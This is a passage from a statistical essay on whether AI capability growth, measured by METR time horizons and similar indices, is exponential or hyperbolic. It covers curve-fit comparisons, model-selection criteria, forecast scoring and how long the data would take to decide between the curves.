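As q grows, this approaches H0·e^(gt), and the critical date goes to infinity. A logistic also approaches an exponential as its ceiling goes to infinity. If all three curves are fitted by minimising the same error, neither the hyperbola nor the logistic can fit worse than the exponential, so a slightly better fit is not evidence for either.

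This also limits what the critic's refit showed. The exponential fit the data better than a hyperbola with q fixed at 2, but it could not have done so if q had been free. In the original post, the hyperbola's error kept falling until q reached 40.

The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) is a standard way to decide whether an improvement is large enough. For n data points and a sum of squared errors RSS,

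AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

where p is the number of parameters in the curve plus one for the size of the noise. The lowest value wins. With 15 models, the terms that depend on p add up to 8.2 for an exponential and 12 for a hyperbola or logistic. To come out ahead, the curve with the extra parameter has to reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 22%. The log-periodic formula described earlier, with its seven parameters, would have to reduce it by 88%.

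The penalty can't correct an unfair choice of error measure. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid whose average squared error was 92% below that of METR's exponential, so the sigmoid would have passed this test easily. The formula also doesn't count the analyst's decisions. An analyst who tries three starting dates and two definitions of the frontier, then reports the combination in which the hyperbola does best, has in effect used more parameters than the formula includes. The analyst can avoid this problem by reporting all six results.

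### Tracing every possible critical date

A fitting program will return a best critical date, tc, even when the data contain almost no information about it. To see which dates the data support, the analyst fixes tc at each of many values, refits the other parameters and records the error. With 15 models and three parameters, an approximate 95% interval contains every date whose sum of squared errors is less than about 1.4 times the smallest.

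If the error has a clear minimum and rises well above this threshold on both sides, the data constrain the date. If it keeps falling as tc moves into the future, or levels off below the threshold, the data give at most an earliest possible date. If the error is smallest just after the last observation, the curve may be fitting one high measurement too closely.

For the 2025 hyperbola, the critic's unexplained discrepancy between errors of 0.141 and 0.209 at q = 2 affects whether the corresponding date falls inside the interval. The best-fitting hyperbola has an error no larger than the exponential's, which is 0.107. An error of 0.141 is 1.3 times that, which could leave the date inside the interval if the fit used about 15 models. An error of 0.209 is almost twice 0.107 and would exclude the date.

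Pedersen used a simpler version of this check in his tongue-in-cheek calculation of the singularity's date. He took five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. To each he fitted

y = k/(tc − t) + c

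and searched for the date with the best fit. For four of the series, no date stood out. The later the critical date, the better the hyperbola fitted, all the way to the edge of the search range. A hyperbola with a very distant critical date is almost a straight line, so this means that a line describes those series at least as well and that the fit has detected no pole, the point where the curve becomes infinite. A careless analyst would have reported the edge of the search range as a forecast. (The Copilot series could never have helped, since it has two data points and the curve has two constants to fit them with.)

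Only the count of papers about emergence had a best date within the range, in 2034. Pedersen then removed one series at a time. Removing the paper count moved the shared date to the edge of the range, while removing any other series changed nothing. He later corrected three MMLU scores, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. His forecast therefore depends entirely on the paper count, as he admits.

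The check is good at rejecting false poles but can't confirm a real one, because it compares the hyperbola only with a straight line, and exponential data also curve upwards. At any point, Pedersen's hyperbola has the same relative curvature as an exponential with growth rate g if tc lies 2/g years later. If the number of papers doubled every year, the method would therefore find a critical date roughly three years after the middle of the data. To detect a pole, the check must also show that the hyperbola fits better than an exponential.

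### The hyperbolic dates that have passed

The August 2025 post gave a separate critical date for each value of q:

| q | Critical date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The later dates are about 196 days apart, close to the 198 days that the limiting formula tc = q/g gives for each increase of 1 in q, using the growth rate of 1.84 a year from the critic's exponential fit. The data mainly determined the growth rate, and the choice of q then determined the date. The post's author excluded values of q above 3 because exponents in physical systems are usually close to 1, and because he expected the time horizon to pass one month only shortly before the singularity. At q = 40, where the error stopped falling, the same spacing would put the critical date in the mid-2040s.

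The first three dates have passed and METR's estimates are still finite, so those three curves have failed. The post also gives how long before each critical date the curve reaches a one-month horizon. If a month is counted as 167 working hours, this is enough to reconstruct the curves and see when they failed. The table gives time horizons in hours at each model's release.

| Model | Exponential | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 5 | METR |
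|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.6 | 21 | 10 | 7.4 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 16 | date passed | 584 | 48 | about 40 |

The curve with q = 3 did better than the exponential for the two Claude models, even though the original argument for it was wrong. It then predicted a horizon for GPT-6 Astra almost 15 times the reported one. Anyone who had judged the curves in February 2026 would have favoured a hyperbola whose critical date was only nine months away.

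Hyperbolic growth could still be right even though these three curves failed. The curve with q = 5 is close to the latest figure, and its critical date is more than a year away. But the table doesn't show that this curve is better than an exponential, because METR's later estimates come from newer suites and the figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. If the newer suites still give horizons 56% longer, as they did for GPT-5, 40 hours corresponds to about 26 hours on the original scale. That is 1.6 times the exponential's prediction and a little over half the hyperbola's.

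The two curves separate quickly from here. For 1 June 2027, the exponential predicts a horizon of 64 hours, and the hyperbola with q = 5 predicts about 3,900 hours. Even a rough measurement could be enough to distinguish them by then, provided METR has tasks long enough for the measurement.

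## What the curve comparisons have found, and how much data would decide

METR made the earliest of these comparisons itself. In March 2025 it fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released since early 2019. The exponential was a much better fit than the other two, according to METR. (A hyperbola whose exponent is free to vary can't fit worse than an exponential, so METR must have held some constant fixed or used a different fitting method.)

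Later comparisons agree that time horizons have grown faster since about 2024, but they don't yet show whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The broadest comparison so far is the study that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers four measures: ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in its analysis means exponential growth in the horizon itself. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t the time in years:

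| Epoch's name | Formula | Meaning if y is the log of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two exponentials, with a jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | Exponential, with at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Growth rate rises, but ever more slowly |
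| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p > 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | The logarithm itself reaches infinity at t0 |

The last curve is more extreme than the hyperbola C/(tc − t)^q that most singularity forecasts use for time horizons. The hyperbola's logarithm is ln C − q·ln(tc − t), which rises far more slowly near the critical date than the last curve's b/(t0 − t). Epoch therefore didn't test the usual hyperbola on METR's data, although the quadratic and the power law can approximate it while the critical date is far away.

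Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window validation. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024, measured how badly the curve predicted later models, then added one observation at a time and repeated the test. It recorded errors for the next observation and for everything within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the 6-month error in advance as the main test. This method automatically penalises needless parameters, because a curve that uses them to fit noise predicts later data poorly.

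Epoch also repeated the comparisons on four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values of the record, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether the ranking changed. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

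Progress on ECI, time horizons and mathematics had clearly sped up relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

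On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models on this benchmark have no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted, so Epoch warns that work with results that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

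The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about the shape of the speed-up. Two curves that start at the same pace barely separate in six months. In the earlier worked example, both curves first double the time horizon in 4 months, and each later doubling on the hyperbola takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months, the hyperbola is only 3% above the exponential. The six-month test mainly detects whether a line fitted to all the past data has fallen behind the current pace, which happens after a single step up in pace as well as during a continuing acceleration. The test period, January 2024 to April 2026, was also short, with room for only four six-month windows that don't overlap.

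The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Expanding-window validation kept later scores out of each fit, but Epoch already knew when progress had sped up when it decided to separate reasoning models from other models. Epoch says the division isn't clean, because developers also began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

### Four curves for METR's task data

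Epoch fitted curves to one horizon per model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post, instead fitted a single Bayesian model to results on individual tasks. Such a model starts from stated assumptions (the prior) and updates them with the data. This one gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For each of four assumed curves of ability over time, the post calculated when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years. It links the longer threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder.

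| Ability over time | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
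| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differ by at most about 6 points in total across every model's attempts at METR's 228 tasks. But the straight line and the quadratic predict dates for the 125-year horizon that are two and a half years apart, and the saturating curve hardly ever reaches it. The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data didn't support it.

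The post also fitted a curve with a singularity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A critical date from such a fit mostly reflects the prior.

One of the METR staff members who replied in the comments pointed out that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with an exponent slightly above one would fit the whole period best. When the post's author added the older models, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points, but the data then had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author preferred to leave the older models out, which also removes most of the evidence about when growth changed pace.

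The other dispute was about 80% horizons. The post claimed that METR's figures are about ten times too high because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. When tasks are chosen at random, the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's staff answered that their method never calculates a typical difficulty, and that its curve already reflects the variation in difficulty because it is fitted to all tasks of a given length. The author withdrew the claim about what METR's method measures but kept the lower estimates.

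A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected the post had mistaken errors in estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The shape of the trend hardly changes either way, but in the post's tables the lower estimates delay the 80% thresholds by about 20 months under the straight line and 10 or 11 months under the quadratic.

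Uncertainty in human completion times is a bigger problem for the forecasts. The post treats these times as exactly known, which its author says makes its intervals too narrow. In the January 2026 suite, which the post used, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The statistician recalled hearing that, among tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

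### Horizons measured against human reliability

People also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success rate is therefore the wrong standard for human-level work. It defines a human-relative horizon as the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours, while its 50% horizon was 137 minutes. The testers' own 50% horizon was 98 minutes.

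Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post's statistical comparison, which penalises the hyperbola for its extra parameter, gave the hyperbola a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, with 0.55 against 0.45. The hyperbola predicted that AI would beat the testers at every task length on 2 September 2026. METR's testers had an estimated 22% chance of finishing a 16-hour task, and METR considers them poorly motivated on long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the date moves to 28 December 2026, and at 80%, to 16 April 2027.

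The argument for an infinity follows from the success curves. With odds of success of (h/t)^b for the model and (g/t)^c for the testers, the two curves cross at a length T given by

ln T = (b·ln h − c·ln g)/(b − c)

As b approaches c, the denominator goes to zero and T goes to infinity. This requires only that the model's success rate start higher than the testers' and fall no faster as tasks get longer, not that the model succeed at tasks of unlimited length.

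The same formula explains much of the fast growth. If the slopes b and c stay constant, T grows as h to the power b/(b − c). Each doubling of task length lowered the log odds of success by 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by 0.38 for the human testers, so the power is 0.58/(0.58 − 0.38), or 2.9. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the human-relative horizon doubles every 2.3 months, close to the reported 1.9. This growth is still exponential, and it would be hyperbolic only if the models' slopes kept approaching the human slope.

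The evidence for that is weak. The slopes show only a noisy trend, with an R² of about 0.3, and extrapolating it puts the crossing around 2029. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions from a single slope for all models, which also counts against any convergence. According to the post, its statistical comparison is sensitive to which models are included, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Claude Opus 4.5, which came out as the author was finishing the analysis, seemed to strongly confirm the hyperbola. Its slope was 0.40 and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At that length, both the model and the testers would succeed about five times in a million. The horizon is extremely sensitive to the slope, and a slope of 0.42 would have reduced it to about 8 million minutes. A commenter suspected that unexpected failures on shorter tasks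 caused the flat slope, and the author agreed that the model was slightly less reliable on short tasks than GPT-5 models. If people could finish half of the 16-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a human-relative horizon of 35.9 minutes, less than the 39.4 minutes of its predecessor in the comparison.

The author rightly concludes that METR needs better human baselines. Until they exist, the measure can't be used to test for hyperbolic growth. Reaching infinity on this measure would also mean less than it sounds. On the measured baseline, Claude Opus 4.5 had in effect caught up with the testers at every practical task length by November 2025, while METR's 50% horizons kept rising, from a few hours to many.

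### One step up or steady acceleration

METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time shortens with each later starting date, which at first looks like clear evidence of continuing acceleration.

A single structural break produces the same pattern. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 279 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that. A line fitted to data from 2019 onward averages over both periods, while one fitted to data from 2024 onward covers only the fast period. The table compares this break with a hyperbola with q = 4.5 and a critical date in September 2026, assuming evenly spaced measurements up to the end of 2025.

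| Fit starts in | METR | One step at the start of 2024 | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 108 days | 111 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 days | 89 days |

The step and the hyperbola differ by only three days in the middle row, and METR's interval in that row is 54 days wide. Doubling times from overlapping periods can't distinguish between the two explanations.

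Growth rates over shorter periods should distinguish the curves better, but the measurements are too noisy. In METR's January data, the frontier time horizon doubled every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, then every 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the corrected figures, the doubling time between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was 56 days. Taken literally, these figures mean that the pace of progress halved and then more than tripled within a year.

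The measured speed-up also depends on the choice of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's original suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which resembles a steady speed-up. The newer suite makes growth since 2024 look much faster, and METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, measuring progress in difficulty for AI would move some of the speed-up from 2024 to later years.

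The explanations differ in what they predict next:

- After a lasting step, the doubling time stays near its new value, about three to four months.
- After a temporary step, it goes back towards seven months. *METR Time Horizons* expected this once reinforcement learning could no longer grow faster than total compute.
- Under steady acceleration, each doubling is shorter than the last. In the worked example, a doubling that takes 4 months at the start takes 2.8 months a year later and 1.6 months after two years.

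So far, 2026 looks more like a lasting step. The hyperbola in the table would have doubled about every 40 days at the start of the year and reached infinity in September. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, the frontier doubled about every 93 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and that model. Faisal reports that METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists a later METR fit with data up to April, in which the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, almost unchanged from January. The comparison is rough, because METR corrected its method in March and changed its tasks in November. It is also evidence only against strong acceleration, because if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the change would hardly show in a record of this length.

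The same dispute has started over Anthropic's models. METR's report of 5 November 2026 used AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares two constant rates on either side of a chosen date, so it measures the size of the change but can't show that growth is still accelerating.

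thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone allow a simpler reading, a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change of pace otherwise. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the data quite well. METR's trend is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the change, so dprkay's line would rise by about 25. After a year the two would differ by some 4 points, less than one doubling of the time horizon at the usual conversion.

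Outsiders can't settle this by checking the analysis. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary and that the scores come from well-specified tests.

### How long until the data can decide

How long a test needs depends on how the gap between the worked example's hyperbola and exponential compares with METR's 95% intervals. The upper end of the interval is 2.2 times the estimate for GPT-5, 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

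| Months | Hyperbola relative to exponential | Compared with METR's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.03 times | Far too small to see |
| 12 | 1.3 times | Well inside all three |
| 18 | 2.3 times | At the upper end for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 24 | 6.5 times | Above the upper end for all three |

A single measurement could therefore start to separate the curves after a year and a half if it is as precise as GPT-5's, or after about two years if it is as imprecise as Claude Opus 4.6's. The second case is realistic for models near the limit of a task suite. Lee reports that when METR published the Opus 4.6 estimate, its researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

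Several measurements distinguish the curves better than one, but the analyst loses much of that advantage if they can refit the exponential after seeing the data. Over two years, an exponential that doubles every 2.8 months stays within a factor of about 1.6 of the hyperbola and would look like a good fit. The next table shows how long it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting the hyperbola, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes one new measurement each quarter, with independent errors.

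| Typical error of one measurement | Both forecasts fixed in advance | Exponential refitted to the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.35 | 16 months | 24 months |
| Factor of 1.5 (as for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) | 18 months | 26 months |
| Factor of 2 (as for Claude Opus 4.6) | 21 months | 30 months |

Fixing both forecasts in advance saves about eight months, more than improving the measurements from the worst row to the best would save. If the count starts from METR's November 2026 update, the data could decide between two fixed forecasts around the middle of 2028.

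The strength of the acceleration matters more than either. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the hyperbola is 2.2 times as high as the exponential after 12 months and 5.5 times as high after 15. If each takes only 5% less, the hyperbola is 1.9 times as high after 24 months and 6.3 times as high after 36. When a forecast assumes mild acceleration, neither the forecaster nor critics can reasonably expect the data to settle the question early.

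More long tasks would let the data decide between the curves sooner. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The curves differ by a factor of 2.3 after about 18 months and 4.4 after about 22, so the extra tasks brought a decision roughly four months closer.

But the tasks also have to get longer as the models improve. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, after 18 months the exponential reaches about 900 hours, or five months of full-time work, and the hyperbola reaches about 2,000 hours, or a year. To tell these apart directly, METR would need tasks of both lengths, and timing even one person on a year-long task would take most of the 18-month test period. METR would therefore have to estimate nearly all of the human times, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in those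 estimates would be as large as the difference between the two curves.

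## How to score the forecast as each result arrives

Even with both forecasts fixed in advance, METR's data may not distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential until about the middle of 2028. Each earlier result still provides some information, which a forecaster can record as a predictive quantile. This is the fraction of the model's predicted distribution that lies below the result, so a result at the predicted median has a quantile of 0.5.

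To score the forecast against a new result, the forecaster fits the curve only to earlier data and then simulates it forward thousands of times. Each simulation uses slightly different parameters, because the fit leaves them uncertain, and adds random shocks and measurement error. The simulated values form the predicted distribution. The forecaster records where the actual result falls in it, then adds the result to the data and refits the curve to forecast the next one.

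Suppose the model predicts a time horizon of 10 hours and is typically off by a factor of 1.5. A measurement of 15 hours is one standard deviation above the prediction on a logarithmic scale, so its quantile is 0.84. A measurement of 22.5 hours is two standard deviations above it, so its quantile is 0.98.

If the model is right, the quantiles are uniform, with a tenth of them below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If they cluster around 0.5, the predicted range was too wide, and if they cluster near 0 and 1, it was too narrow. The quantiles also have to be independent, so that one result's quantile doesn't help predict the next. The quantiles 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1 are evenly spread, but a model that produces them in that order is getting steadily worse.

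This test doesn't require a rival curve. Comparing an exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic only shows which of the three fits best, and all three may be wrong.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

The fullest example comes from economic history. Roodman fitted his hyperbolic model with random shocks to 35 estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The estimates run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Informally, the model is

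growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is output and δ is a constant rate of appreciation or depreciation. B came out at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to a hyperbola with q of about 1.8. The median year of infinite output, 2047, has a standard error of 8 years.

Setting s to zero turns this into a model of exponential growth, and Roodman found overwhelming evidence against that restriction. He repeated the comparison on three other versions of the series, which added estimates back to a million BCE, annual figures after 1950, or both, and the exponential model failed on all three.

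He then tested the quantiles for this series and three related ones, with France representing the most advanced economies. The last three columns of the table give p-values. Each is the chance of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if the column's hypothesis were true, so a low value is evidence against the hypothesis.

| Series | Median year of infinity | Growth is exponential | Quantiles are uniform | Quantiles are independent |
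|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 2047 | below 0.001 | 0.489 | 0.007 |
| World population | 2175 | below 0.001 | 0.795 | below 0.001 |
| World output per person | 2028 | below 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| French output per person | 2065 | 0.016 | 0.426 | 0.047 |

The hyperbolic model beats the exponential on all four series, but it fails the independence test on three of them and is borderline on the fourth. It passes the uniformity test on world output, though Roodman suspects that 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. With annual data after 1950, the model fails both tests.

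These p-values come from a single fit to the whole record, so each observation was tested against a curve it had helped to shape. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, removes this circularity by fitting only to earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to the estimates up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two observations, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the early industrial revolution.

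Roodman calculated 14 such quantiles, from 1600 to 2019. If they were uniform and independent, a run of three above 0.9 would occur anywhere in the 14 only about 1% of the time. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. The four quantiles from 1990 onwards are all low, because output has grown more slowly than its earlier history implied.

In the fit to the whole record, the quantiles keep falling from 1960 onward, and the growth law explains why. For each decade, the table compares the growth rate that Roodman's preferred parameters predict from output at the start of the decade with the average growth that followed.

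| Decade | Growth law, per year | Actual, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970s | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000s | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010s | 6.0% | 3.5% |

By 2019 the law implied growth of about 7% a year, faster than world output actually grew. As with the 1960 population forecast, growth was first above the curve's rate and then fell further and further below it.

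The chart that makes the model look best shows none of this. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles for twelve thousand years. But the simulated histories spread out so widely that a few decades of slow growth barely change actual output's percentile. Its percentiles are also strongly correlated over time, since a world that is rich in one century usually starts the next one rich. Only the step from one observation to the next provides a new test of the model.

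### A critical date that keeps receding

When Roodman stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median year of infinite output was 2031. Running it to 2019 gives 2047. In 19 years, the date moved 16 years further away, which is twice its standard error. (An alternative output series by the economist Bradford De Long, also stopped in 2000, gave 2022.)

A date that keeps receding like this is what a hyperbola produces when growth isn't hyperbolic. On the curve C/(tc − t)^q, the growth rate at time t is

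g = q/(tc − t), so tc = t + q/g

If the forecaster keeps q fixed and the data grow at a constant rate g, the critical date always lies q/g years ahead, so it moves a year later with each year that passes. With q at 1.8 and world output growing at 3.7% a year, the critical date is always about 50 years away. Roodman's date is closer because his fit also uses thousands of years of older data, in which growth accelerated.

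The speed at which the date recedes shows how much of the required acceleration is missing. If g′ is the yearly change in the growth rate, then

change in tc per year = 1 − q·g′/g²

On a true hyperbola, g′ equals g²/q, so the date does not move. Under exponential growth, g′ is zero and the date recedes by a year each year. If growth accelerates half as fast as the hyperbola requires, the date recedes by six months a year. The formula applies to a date calculated from the current growth rate with q fixed. In a fit to a long record, old data slow the date's movement and q can change, as it did slightly in Roodman's fits. The 16-year shift in his date over 19 years is therefore only a rough measure of how far acceleration fell short of what the hyperbola requires.

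Time-horizon forecasts with a fixed doubling ratio have the same weakness. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time left until the critical date is ten times the current doubling time. A forecaster who measured a 4-month doubling time in November 2025 would have put the date in March 2029. If doublings still take 4 months in November 2026, the same method gives March 2030. Each forecast looks reasonable by itself, and a forecaster can see the failure only by comparing the dates.

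The predicted date can slip even if the model is correct. A halt in training delays it by the length of the halt, and estimates of tc vary because growth rates are noisy, though that noise should move them earlier as well as later. A workable rule is to refit the model on fixed dates, publish every estimate of tc, and count the model as failing if the date has moved later by more than half the time elapsed and by more than twice its original standard error.

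### One year of time horizons

METR's measurements allow a small test of this kind for AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster could have started from that figure and a doubling time of 207 days, close to METR's long-run seven months. The exponential version keeps that doubling time, while the hyperbolic version makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026. The exponential version predicts a time horizon of 191 minutes for that date, and the hyperbolic version predicts 200.

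METR measured 719 minutes, or 11 hours 59 minutes. Both forecasts were far too low and would have failed even with an allowed error of a factor of 2.

The next table adds the same two curves with an initial doubling time of 4 months. The quantiles are based on assumed log errors of about 0.64 in the new measurement (implied by METR's interval), 0.3 in the starting value, and 0.2 from the usual scatter around the trend. Together these give a typical error of a factor of 2.1.

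| Forecast from 60 minutes in February 2025 | Prediction for February 2026 | Quantile of the 719 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 191 minutes | 0.96 |
| First doubling in 207 days, each later one 10% shorter | 200 minutes | 0.96 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 430 minutes | 0.76 |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 541 minutes | 0.65 |

The slow hyperbola came slightly closer than the slow exponential, but it gave the actual result only about 1.1 times the probability density that the exponential did, and both were wrong by a factor of more than 3.5. The faster exponential gave the result 3.6 times the density that the slow hyperbola did. The slow forecasts were wrong mainly about the pace. Beating an exponential therefore doesn't confirm a particular superexponential curve, just as it didn't confirm Roodman's model.

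METR noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before, so the 4-month pace isn't purely hindsight. Still, nobody had good reason to be sure of that pace then.

Changes in METR's method complicate the comparison. The 719-minute result comes from the newer task suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 56% longer than on the original. If Claude Opus 4.6 gained as much from the change, a forecaster who had committed to the original suite would have seen about 461 minutes. That is still 2.4 times the slow exponential's prediction, but its quantile is 0.88 rather than 0.96, which is not very unusual for a single result. METR's correction of March 2026, by contrast, made the gap between result and prediction smaller.

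Scoring several models against one old forecast can count the same error repeatedly. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 207-day doubling time predicts a time horizon of 104 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 214. Every later prediction from that starting point includes the same shortfall. If the forecaster restarts from each new measurement, the forecast is 308 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, against a measured 293, and 374 for Claude Opus 4.6, against a measured 719. The 207-day trend then has two large misses and one close prediction, which is weaker evidence against it than three misses in a row.

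If each forecast starts from a single measurement, an overestimate of one model raises the prediction for the next. Refitting the curve to all earlier models reduces this problem. METR's errors are correlated across models, so several results in a row can fall at high quantiles of the forecast even when the curve is correct. The simulations should therefore redraw the tasks for all models together.

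GPT-6 Astra extends the test to 18 months, if the second-hand figure of about 40 hours is right. The slow exponential predicts 6.4 hours and the slow hyperbola 7.8, so both now underestimate by more than before. The faster exponential predicts 24 hours and the faster hyperbola 55. The reported figure lies between these two and is within measurement error of both.

### How AI 2027's forecasts scored

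The April 2025 scenario AI 2027 contained enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures advanced in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The project later put the figure nearer 75%.

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 35, which moves the date to spring 2028. At 75%, they become 31, which moves it to late 2027. This conversion assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the forecast pace. The real delay could be longer, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and slower early progress would also delay that speed-up.

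An average grade can hide errors in opposite directions. The 80% grade for AI companies' finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which were behind it. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17%, largely because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was made before METR published its study in which AI tools slowed developers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

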